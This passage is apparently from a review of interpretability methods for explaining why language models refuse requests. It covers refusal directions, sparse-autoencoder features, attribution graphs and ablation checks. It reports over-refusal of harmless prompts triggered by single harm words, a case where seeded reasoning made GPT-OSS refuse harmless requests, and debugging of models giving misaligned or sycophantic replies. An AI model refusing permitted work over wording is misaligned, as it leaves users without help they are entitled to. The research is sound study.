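A model's representation of harm may also not determine whether it refuses. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary how much computation each token receives. A probe could read harmful intent from the middle layers, but in some cases the reply depended on whether a later layer ran. In one case, the model declined to write a fake news report only when layer 21 ran. Another 170 pairs of runs showed no such change.

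### What refusal reads in OLMo-3

If a model can represent harm without refusing, its refusals may depend on only part of what it represents. Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgement, assuming that a model draws on its knowledge of morality when it judges whether an act is wrong. A refusal might draw on the same knowledge or on something narrower.

The experiment used 42 pairs of requests with similar wording. An illustrative pair asks for help embezzling from an employer and for help managing the employer's funds honestly. Reblitz-Richardson also derived a set of directions that represent moral content in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Instead of patching whole activations between the two requests in a pair, Reblitz-Richardson patched only the part that lay along the first $k$ moral directions. The result is a fraction of the full patch's effect:

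$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of patching only the first } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of the full patch}}$$

Reblitz-Richardson measured this fraction separately for the activation's projection onto the refusal direction and onto a direction that separates approving from disapproving judgements:

| Moral directions patched | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
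|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The share for judgement kept rising as the patch included more moral content, while the share for refusal levelled off after three directions. Patching a single harm direction gave a refusal share of 0.33, slightly more than patching all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a narrow signal of harm and depends little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

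Even the harm direction reproduced only a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what makes the refusal direction respond differently to the paired requests is still unidentified. "Refusal reads harm" describes only the largest part identified so far.

The difference between the two curves is also uncertain. The levelling-off appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't calculate a confidence interval for the gap at each step. The interval for a related overall difference of 0.21 runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The curves also show changes in internal scores, not in replies. Connecting these scores to actual refusals is difficult in OLMo-3 because it refused only about 17% of requests at the most severe level of one test.

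Other models gave different results:

| Model | Result for refusal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect, about the same as for judgement (0.79), and harm alone 0.59 | Measured at one layer, which Reblitz-Richardson had some freedom to choose |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moral directions reproduced 0.54, and harm alone 0.38 | With 19 pairs, the gap of 0.12 between refusal and judgement could be zero |
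| GPT-OSS-20B | During reasoning, the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 to harm and 0.13 to other moral content | Correlation only, with no patching |

Llama's refusals seem to draw on broad moral content, unlike OLMo-3's. It is still unclear whether Qwen's do. GPT-OSS, which reasons in text before it answers, looks more like OLMo-3, but its refusals also depend on that reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested.

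Reblitz-Richardson treats only the OLMo-3 experiment as the causal test of what refusal responds to, and uses the results for the other three models to check whether the pattern is consistent. A developer working on Llama's Python refusal therefore has no good reason to assume that it depends on a narrow harm signal.

### Scores that reflect a single word

A narrow signal could respond to alarming words regardless of what the request means. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested this in eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added one unrelated harm word to the end of prompts that all eight had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

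To see what the words had in common, they appended 24 harm words, and neutral words of matching length, to each of 96 prompts. Subtracting the activations for the neutral version removed most of the prompt's own contribution. In Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all the harm words shifted the remaining activation in a similar direction, and larger shifts correlated with larger increases in refusal. Adding this direction to prompts without a harm word also increased refusals in every model, which supports the view that it plays a causal role.

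The result closest to the Python case comes from harmless prompts that the models refused. Replacing one influential word with a harmless synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a word with little influence changed them by at most 2. Language models, not people, checked that the replacements preserved the meaning. If the meaning was preserved, part of the original refusal rate depended on vocabulary rather than on what the user wanted.

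A model can react to a harm word as part of the request rather than in isolation. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added harm words to harmless prompts, and 98.6% of the resulting refusals treated the added word as part of the request. "Kill" could therefore raise the Python request's score directly or by leading the model to misread the whole question, and the score would look the same either way.

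### What a high score can support

In the invented example, the "kill" prompt scores 4.2 and the "stop" prompt 2.0. The developer can say that the "kill" prompt's activation looks more like those of refused requests. To say that the model refused because it detected harm, the developer would also have to show what the score represents and whether it caused this refusal.

For the first, the developer could also score the prompt on a harmfulness direction at the question mark. A low harmfulness score there and a high refusal score at the end would fit Zhao and colleagues' pattern for wrongly refused requests, and the explanation "the model thought this was harmful" would probably be wrong. A high harmfulness score would make that explanation more plausible, but the word "kill" alone could also produce a high score.

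For the second, the developer could patch only the activation's component along the refusal direction. To give the "kill" activation the "stop" prompt's score, the developer would move it 2.2 units back along $\hat{r}$, from (3, 3) to (1.68, 1.24). If the model then answers, the difference in score was necessary for this refusal. If it still refuses, the difference was not necessary, and another direction or a decision made in an earlier layer may be responsible. Moving the "stop" activation the same distance the other way would test whether the difference is sufficient to cause a refusal.

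## Naming the concepts involved with sparse features

A refusal may depend on the "kill" prompt's score on the refusal direction, but violent wording, a sensitive topic or a tendency to apologise could each have raised that score. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into smaller parts, many of which people can name. Attribution then estimates how much each part contributed to the refusal.

### Rewriting an activation as a few features

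A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, define it with two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into $f(x)$, a list with one number for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's number, plus a constant. Training minimises

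$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some autoencoders limit activity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores, and a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every feature below a learned threshold.

The "kill" prompt had the invented activation (3, 3). An autoencoder with three active features might rewrite it as

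$$(3,3) = 2.5\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 1.5\,(1,\,0) + 1.0\,(0,\,1)$$

Training produces the directions but doesn't name them. To name a feature, people or language models look at the texts that activate it most strongly. Neuronpedia, a public website of features, uses GPT-4o-mini for this. If the first feature's strongest examples were about fights and killings, its name might be "violence". Suppose the second responds to apologies and the third to software.

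### Estimating what each feature contributed

A feature can be very active without affecting the reply. To estimate its effect, researchers multiply its activation by the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the feature's activation rose slightly:

$$A_i = f_i \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = f_i \times (g \cdot d_i)$$

Here $m$ is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "To", $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the whole activation, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. With an invented gradient of (2, −1), the three features have these attributions:

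| Feature | Activation | Direction | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Apologies | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Software | 1.0 | (0, 1) | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The violence feature is the most active, but the apology feature contributes three times as much. The software feature pushes the model towards answering.

The attribution estimates the effect of removing the feature by assuming that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, but the gradient often changes. Suppose a later component responds fully to any violence activation above 1. At 2.5, a slightly higher or lower activation makes no difference, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, even though removing the feature could end the refusal.

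### Features that cause refusals

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for features that refusals depend on in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful prompt, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction, discarded those that had little effect on the probability that the reply would begin with "I", and ablated the rest as a group. Across 861 prompts, the search kept 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. These ablations ended most of Llama's refusals and about a third of Gemma's. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features ended no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma.

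Most of the features had no obvious connection with harm. Prakash and colleagues sorted Llama's 110 features by their Neuronpedia descriptions. Seven concerned harm, violence or safety, seven concerned sexual themes, 26 concerned punctuation or programming, and 59 fitted no group. Some of the descriptions may be wrong, or refusal may partly depend on features that represent the format of a conversation.

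They also had three annotators assign 70 features to categories of harmful prompt, such as privacy violations. The annotators' majority choices matched the categories of the prompts that activated the features only 13.42% of the time. But a feature counted as belonging to a category if any prompt in that category activated it, and by this standard 15 of 23 randomly chosen features belonged to all five categories. The low agreement may therefore reflect the standard as much as the names.

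A more serious problem for attribution is that 77 of Llama's 110 features were inactive on prompts for which the search had marked them as critical. When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372. They concluded that removing some active features causes inactive ones to switch on and sustain the refusal. Activation times gradient gives every inactive feature an attribution of zero, because its activation is zero. A list of the features behind the Python refusal could therefore be accurate for the original run but omit features that would sustain the refusal if the developer removed the listed ones.

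The features that researchers find also depend on which tokens and requests they examine. Joad and colleagues, who used features to compare kinds of refusal, read them at the last token before the reply. They note that this position shows the model's commitment to a response rather than earlier features that respond to the input. They also left out harmless requests that the model refused, so their features may not describe cases like the Python one.

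### Polite wording and the first word

Features at that last position may mostly concern how the model words a refusal. Kazei (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. The model sometimes declines factual questions with replies that begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". These are refusals for lack of knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether safety refusals use the same features.

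Kazei trained a probe to separate 147 such refusals from 402 confident wrong answers, then used an autoencoder to break the resulting direction into features. The autoencoder uses 50 of its 32,768 features for each activation. The features that best distinguished refusals represented hedging, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, apologies and the opening word "As", but none clearly represented a lack of knowledge.

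Only the feature for the opening word had a demonstrated effect. When Kazei added this feature's direction to the activations for 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, all 30 replies switched to a refusal opening. Only about a third became full refusals, and the rest returned to answering. Forcing the model to begin with the same words produced about the same proportion of full refusals. The feature seems to control the opening, and the rest of the reply seems to follow from the text already written.

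The apology feature was active in 97% of the refusals, but the replies contained no apologies, and adding the feature's direction at similar strengths did not produce any. From its activity alone, a developer could easily have mistaken the feature for a cause. The autoencoder also reconstructed only about half of the variation in these activations, so it may have missed other causes. Its developers had trained it on the base version of the model, not the version that Kazei studied.

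Counting refusals by their phrasing can add to the emphasis on wording. He et al. report that selected features can steer Qwen3 models towards refusing. They searched for the features using an example refusal that begins "I'm sorry", and counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A feature that only made the model apologise would pass this test.

In the invented example, the apology feature has the largest attribution, but "the model refused because it was about to apologise" would not help the programmer, who needs to know what activated the feature.

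### Following features back through the network

Researchers have begun to trace refusals back through several layers of features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who traced features in early layers that cause activity along the refusal direction in later layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies a more complete method, the attribution graph, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

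They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features that stand in for the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. For each prompt, they used these features to build a replacement model that copies the original model's attention patterns and includes error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.

In the graph, each node is an active feature, a token or an error, and each connection is an estimate of how much one node directly contributed to another. The researchers work backwards from a word in the reply and remove nodes and connections that contributed little. They then group features with related meanings by hand. A graph for the Python request might show "kill" activating a violence feature, which activates a feature for harmful requests, which activates one that makes "Sorry" more likely.

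The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues test it by suppressing groups of features in the original model. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects before that layer. Because this makes some of the tests weaker than they look, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's reply as the most important evidence.

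Their main refusal example is a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone, but mixing them produces a toxic gas, so neither word alone explains the refusal. They traced the refusal back from "I", the first word of "I apologize", then ablated the important groups of features and recorded the new replies.

Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs for 200 harmful prompts to look for features that influence many refusals, and found several dozen that were consistently important. Some features respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and activate others that respond to harmful requests in general. A transcoder trained only on pre-training text had very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about kinds of harm in pre-training, and that later training connects these to general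 features for harmful requests, which trigger refusals.

Sometimes a model refuses because a feature is inactive. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a record of this person. The graph showed that "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations with a user, and that features for known people and answers normally suppress them. For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were suppressed, and Claude answered "Basketball". Because the graph's nodes are features that were active, it would be hard to see what was missing for Batkin without the Jordan prompt for comparison.

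When the researchers boosted the features for known answers, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, as the graph predicted. But boosting the features for unknown names did not make it refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graph captured only part of the mechanism. The default may also differ between models. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default.

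Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. A graph of one puzzling refusal will therefore probably not help a developer.

One reason is that the graphs copy attention patterns without explaining them. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a case in which attention was central. They put 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It got all of them right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user mentioned a harmful plan before asking. The model's internal feature for "correct answer" still favoured the right choice in about 93% of cases.

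Goel and colleagues attribute the errors largely to a feature they named "refuse and redirect", which is active when Claude detects harm and offers an alternative. Together with features that detect harmful phrases, it reduces certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" alone restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature did not reliably do the same, perhaps because the model detects harm in several layers. The results are preliminary, and the model withheld answers rather than openly refusing. Still, the results show that one named feature can have a large effect through a route that the standard graph leaves out.

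### Comparing two replies to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a simpler method at OpenAI. They took prompts to which a model sometimes gave a bad reply and sometimes a good one, and looked for the features that favoured the bad reply. For a feature with direction $d_i$ at token $t$, they calculate

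$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the reply is more probable. This is activation times gradient again, but it compares the activation with its average instead of with zero. They average over the prompt's tokens, subtract the good reply's result from the bad reply's, and then average the differences over many pairs.

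They tested two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave more broadly. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of replies from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they steered one at a time with the 100 features that had the largest differences in attribution, and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

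The same feature came first for both models. Steering with it increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative" because it favoured words such as "outrage" and its strongest examples were heated political arguments. Like Kazei's features, it seems to concern the style of the reply as much as its content.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not study refusals, but their method would suit some of them. If the model refuses the Python request in some samples and answers it in others, the developer can compare the two replies without finding a matched prompt. Both replies follow the same prompt, including the word "kill", so the features that stand out are those that favour one reply over the other. If the model always refuses, there is no answer to compare. The developer could write one, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using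 replies the model itself produced.

### Building safety training from named features

These methods all try to interpret a model after training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, instead tried to make the training itself easier to read. Their method, SAILS, builds on LoRA, which leaves a model's weights $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition, called an adapter:

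$$W' = W + BA$$

For an input $x$, the adapter adds $B(Ax)$ to the output. This is a weighted sum of the columns of $B$, each of which is a direction, and $A$ determines how much of each to add. Wang and colleagues used 16 columns. Ordinary LoRA learns useful directions during training. SAILS first finds features whose activation differs between safe and unsafe replies, combines their directions into a smaller set, and uses these as the starting columns of $B$.

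The resulting models gave safer replies. On Gemma-2-9B, 99.6% of replies to a set of test prompts were safe, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA, although the adapter had only 0.19% as many weights as the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 99.2% and 92.0%. But a safe reply is not always a refusal. When asked how to smuggle drugs, one adapted model replied, "Who is your favorite superhero?" The evaluation also focused on harmful requests and general ability, so it offers little evidence about over-refusal.

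Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using features. If safety depends on $r$ separate directions, the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations recovers only one of them, and the error is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$. An ideal autoencoder could recover them all. This argument applies to subtracting averages but not to every method that works without features, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions without an autoencoder.

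The features that SAILS starts from have readable names, such as "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" and "Data privacy and user consent", but each starting column mixes many of them and so has no single name. Training then rotated the columns by about 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model. At 54 degrees, a column's cosine similarity to its starting direction is only 0.59. An optional penalty reduced the rotation to between 10 and 13 degrees, but lowered the share of safe replies on Gemma-2-2B from 96.8% to 95.2%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rotation limits how strictly anyone can interpret the final directions. They also warn that automatic names can create an "illusion of interpretability", because a name often covers many texts that don't activate the feature.

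Even if the columns had kept their names, the names would not explain the Python refusal. They describe what the adapter can add to the activations, but the matrix $A$ determines when it adds it, and SAILS gives $A$ no names. A developer could calculate $Ax$ for one prompt and see that the adapter had added a large amount of a direction related to moral judgement, but not whether "kill", "Python" or something else had triggered it. The adapter also changes only a few layers, and the rest of the model could cause a refusal independently. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their method explains individual decisions, so the evidence that it makes decisions readable is much weaker than the evidence that it makes replies safer.

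### Whether single features matter

All of these explanations assume that a named feature does something in the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), using features that respond to a single word and its variants because their meaning is easy to check. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, ablating single-word features lowered the logit for the feature's own word significantly more than ablating comparable features did.

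The effects were often small. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, the largest group, the average fall was 0.063. A feature's importance also seemed to depend on which collection of autoencoders it came from. With LlamaScope, a public collection for Llama models, the ablated word returned to within twice its previous rank 96% to 98% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With GemmaScope, the corresponding collection for Gemma models, this happened 62% to 71% of the time for the two Gemma 2 models.

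Part of this difference may come from the models rather than the autoencoders, since Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope and GemmaScope on different models. But they also found smaller differences between two collections on the same model, and they recommend repeating causal tests whenever researchers change autoencoders. None of the tests concerned refusals, but if a developer ablated a LlamaScope feature for "kill" and the model still refused, the word could be responsible anyway, because other features might also represent it.

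The names can also change with the training run. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Two equally careful developers could therefore give the programmer different lists of concepts for the same refusal.

### Near-ties between features

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) identifies a further source of instability in TopK autoencoders. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the scores are 3.00 for apologies, 1.02 for violence and 1.00 for software. If ablating an earlier feature lowers the violence score by only 0.05, software replaces violence in the top two. The software activation jumps from 0 to 1.00, and the violence activation drops from 1.02 to 0. A standard attribution graph predicts the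 small change in the violence score but not the switch, because it considers only features that were active before the ablation.

Such switches were common. In five pairs of autoencoders from very small models, removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li measured prediction errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For one pair, the standard graph's median error was 0.739. When Li added the predicted changes to all the scores and selected the top features again, the median error fell to 0.121.

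Some standard attribution graphs are still reliable. For a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075, because whether they keep a feature doesn't depend on the other features' scores. The corrected graph was also worse at predicting the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, where its average error was 0.285, against 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's description changes more than the model's activation does, so the names attached to a refusal could change even when the activation hardly does.

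Li studied models with only 70 and 160 million parameters and did not test refusals, so near-ties may matter more or less in the models that people use. As with gradient estimates for heads, a developer can avoid much of the problem by using the graph only to choose which features to test. For the number of tests that one prompt usually needs, Li found that rerunning the model for each test was faster than using the corrected graph. For the Python request, the developer should remove the violence and apology features both separately and together, and check whether any dormant features switch on.

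## Checking that an attribution is faithful to the model

The developer may now have several candidate causes for the Python refusal, such as an attention head, a high score on the refusal direction and a feature named "violence". Any of them could be an artefact of the method that found it. To check, the developer can compare the component with random ones, test whether it is necessary and sufficient for the refusal, resample the prompts, try new prompts, and see whether the model's written answer changes along with any internal score.

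### Comparing with random components

Removing any part of a network does some damage, so the size of an effect means little on its own. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random group from the rest of the model, containing the same number of heads and feed-forward blocks. Adapted to refusals, their measure is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{circuit}}}{R_{\text{intact}}}$$

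where $R$ is the number of prompts the model refuses without the random group, without the circuit, and with nothing removed. Suppose a model refuses 90 prompts when intact, 80 without the random group and 30 without the chosen heads. The necessity is then 0.56. If it refuses only 35 without the random group, the necessity is 0.06 and the chosen heads fail the check, because removing almost any heads would have had the same effect.

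Son and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the direction shared by knowledge and safety refusals. In all three models they tested, removing the five heads most aligned with that direction lowered the score along it more than removing random heads did. They add that this result does not establish a complete causal circuit.

A group of components can also pass an ablation test without carrying any information about the request. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model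 depended on a constant signal that, as far as the test could show, was unrelated to any particular city.

The developer can run the same test on a head that seems to cause the Python refusal, replacing its activations with those it had when the model answered requests on other subjects. If zeroing the head ends the refusal but none of these replacements does, the head probably supplies something the model needs for any request.

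*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends comparing results with those from a network whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon found apparent responses to photographs of people. The paper lists cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of random networks, which had learned nothing. If a method finds an equally convincing refusal direction in a randomised copy of the model, its result for the original model is weak evidence of how that model refuses.

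### Testing necessity and sufficiency

Swapping a component's activations between a refused prompt and an answered one, in each direction, tests whether the component is necessary and whether it is sufficient for the refusal. A failed necessity test is easy to misread, because a component can contribute to the refusal and still fail if another component has the same effect.

Suppose heads A and B both respond to "kill", and either is enough to make the model refuse. Let $v$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers, with the working heads in brackets:

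$$v(A,B)=1, \quad v(A)=1, \quad v(B)=1, \quad v(\varnothing)=0$$

Removing A has an effect of $v(A,B)-v(B)=0$, and removing B has an effect of $v(A,B)-v(A)=0$. Removing both has an effect of $v(A,B)-v(\varnothing)=1$.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. The credits always sum to the total effect. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide a head's importance among the head's three kinds of input. With two heads there are only two orders, so

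$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Head B also gets a half. This is better than reporting zero for both, but two different arrangements would give the heads the same credits. In one, the model refuses only if both heads respond. In the other, A causes the refusal and B is a backup that stays inactive unless A fails.

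| Test | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | B is an inactive backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insert A's activation into an answered run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insert B's activation into an answered run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A and of B | ½ each | ½ each | ½ each |

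A 1 means that the change ended the refusal or, for the insertions, caused one. In the last column, the Shapley value gives half the credit to a head that did nothing in the original run. The insertions and the test that holds B fixed distinguish this arrangement from the first. Shapley values also quickly become impractical to compute, since each extra component doubles the number of combinations. Twelve components have 4,096 combinations, and the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B have far too many to test.

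A single number can't always describe how an attention head in a real model interacts with other heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. One head was largely interchangeable with a second, but worked with a third to produce an effect that neither had alone.

### When other components compensate

The inactive backup resembles a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw fails the necessity test even though it broke the bottle. The usual solution is to hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, then ask whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this solution to language models in *Slaying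 the Hydra*.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found a few main heads that supply the name and several backup heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the two groups without holding anything fixed, the backups scored 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. When they held various later heads at their original values, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

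*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate on the same task. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing the three main heads changed this lead by only 0.28. Removing the main heads and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely inactive backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and effect when removed. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose removal now has a larger effect. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage,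 the method ranked the backups no better than chance.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that components switch on to compensate. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true and weakened the main neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switched on would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level, but most of the later components they tested changed linearly as the signal weakened. Of the 81 tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, which oppose the main signal even in the intact model. Counterweights push less against the verdict as that signal weakens, which looks like a repair if only the final output is measured.

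They chose components with an obvious connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold more widely. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes signs of both processes in Pythia-410M, a small research model. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the suppression from other heads fell almost to zero.

The two accounts would give the programmer different explanations. An inactive backup had no part in the refusal, while a counterweight was pushing the model towards answering. Neither caused the refusal, but a developer who looked only at what changed after an ablation could mistake either for a cause. None of these experiments involved refusals, though *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* lists this kind of self-repair among the limits of its head ablations.

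The ablation method also affects the result. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value from another prompt changes its signal by different amounts. If two developers disagree about whether a head is necessary, they may simply have removed different amounts of its signal.

### Resampling the prompts

A ranking of components can depend on which prompts happened to be in the dataset. Researchers test this by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ranking the components again. They measure the overlap between the old and new top ten heads by dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If the lists share eight heads, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

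Frank did this 2,000 times for Qwen3-8B. The overlap was 0.66 for direct logit attribution, so about two of the top ten heads typically changed. It was 0.92 for directional intervention, which weakens one direction in a head's output and measures the effect. Part of the gap may arise because direct attribution ranked all 1,152 heads, while the intervention ranked only the candidates that direct attribution had selected.

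A ranking can also be stable and still measure the wrong thing. The directional ranking was stable with L22.H7 at the top, but L17.H17 ranked higher in the interchange test. Resampling also doesn't show how the ranking would change if the developer changed the measure. When Frank compared refusal words with "The" instead of the first word of the model's own answer, the overall ranking of heads barely changed, but only two of the top five stayed the same.

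In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this second kind of instability much more broadly, searching for GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Mahale then summarized each circuit in a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones, and the typical pair shared only 4% of its connections.

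Changing the sample of prompts caused almost none of this disagreement. The largest single source was the measure of success, but 59% of pairs still disagreed when that was held fixed. An attribution could therefore pass the resampling check and still depend on the developer's other choices. To catch this, the developer can repeat the analysis with a second reasonable measure and a second form of ablation.

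Among circuits of the same size, statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the circuits did contain some information. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and the disagreement could be greater or smaller for refusals.

### Trying new prompts

Resampling reuses the same prompts, so it can't reveal whether a method has learned quirks of those prompts. Probes are especially prone to learning such quirks because an activation contains thousands of numbers, and some combination of those numbers will fit any labels if there are few enough examples. Frank reports that probes for politically sensitive content reached 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on arbitrary labels.

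Testing on a new category of prompt separated the real probes from those trained on arbitrary labels. Frank trained both kinds on all the political topics except one and tested them on the one left out. The real probes still scored between 91% and 100%, while the others fell to chance. A developer who trains a probe to predict refusals should also leave out whole subjects, because "kill a Java process" is barely a new test for a probe that has seen "kill a Python process".

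For a claim about one refusal, the natural new prompts to test are rewordings of the request. Yavuz's second experiment, which used questions with a hidden intermediate step, shows what to expect. The answer to one question was Paris, but reaching it required first working out that the Eiffel Tower is in France. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, which asked only for the country, made the model answer "France" instead. The same 12 neurons had a similar effect on rewordings of the question but a much weaker effect on questions about other subjects.

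If intervening on a head ends the refusal only for the programmer's exact wording, the head fails the check, and the effect may come from incidental punctuation or word order. If the intervention also works for rewordings but not for other refused requests, the head may still explain this refusal, but the developer can't present it as the model's general refusal mechanism.

How well a result carries over from one example to another also depends on the kind of component. Li and Subramani found that the heads and feed-forward blocks shared by at least half of a task's examples typically made up 89% of the circuit for any one example, compared with only 4% for individual neurons. A developer who attributes a refusal to a few neurons may therefore find different ones after a small change of wording, though the neurons were more specific to their task than the heads and blocks.

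### Checking the written answer

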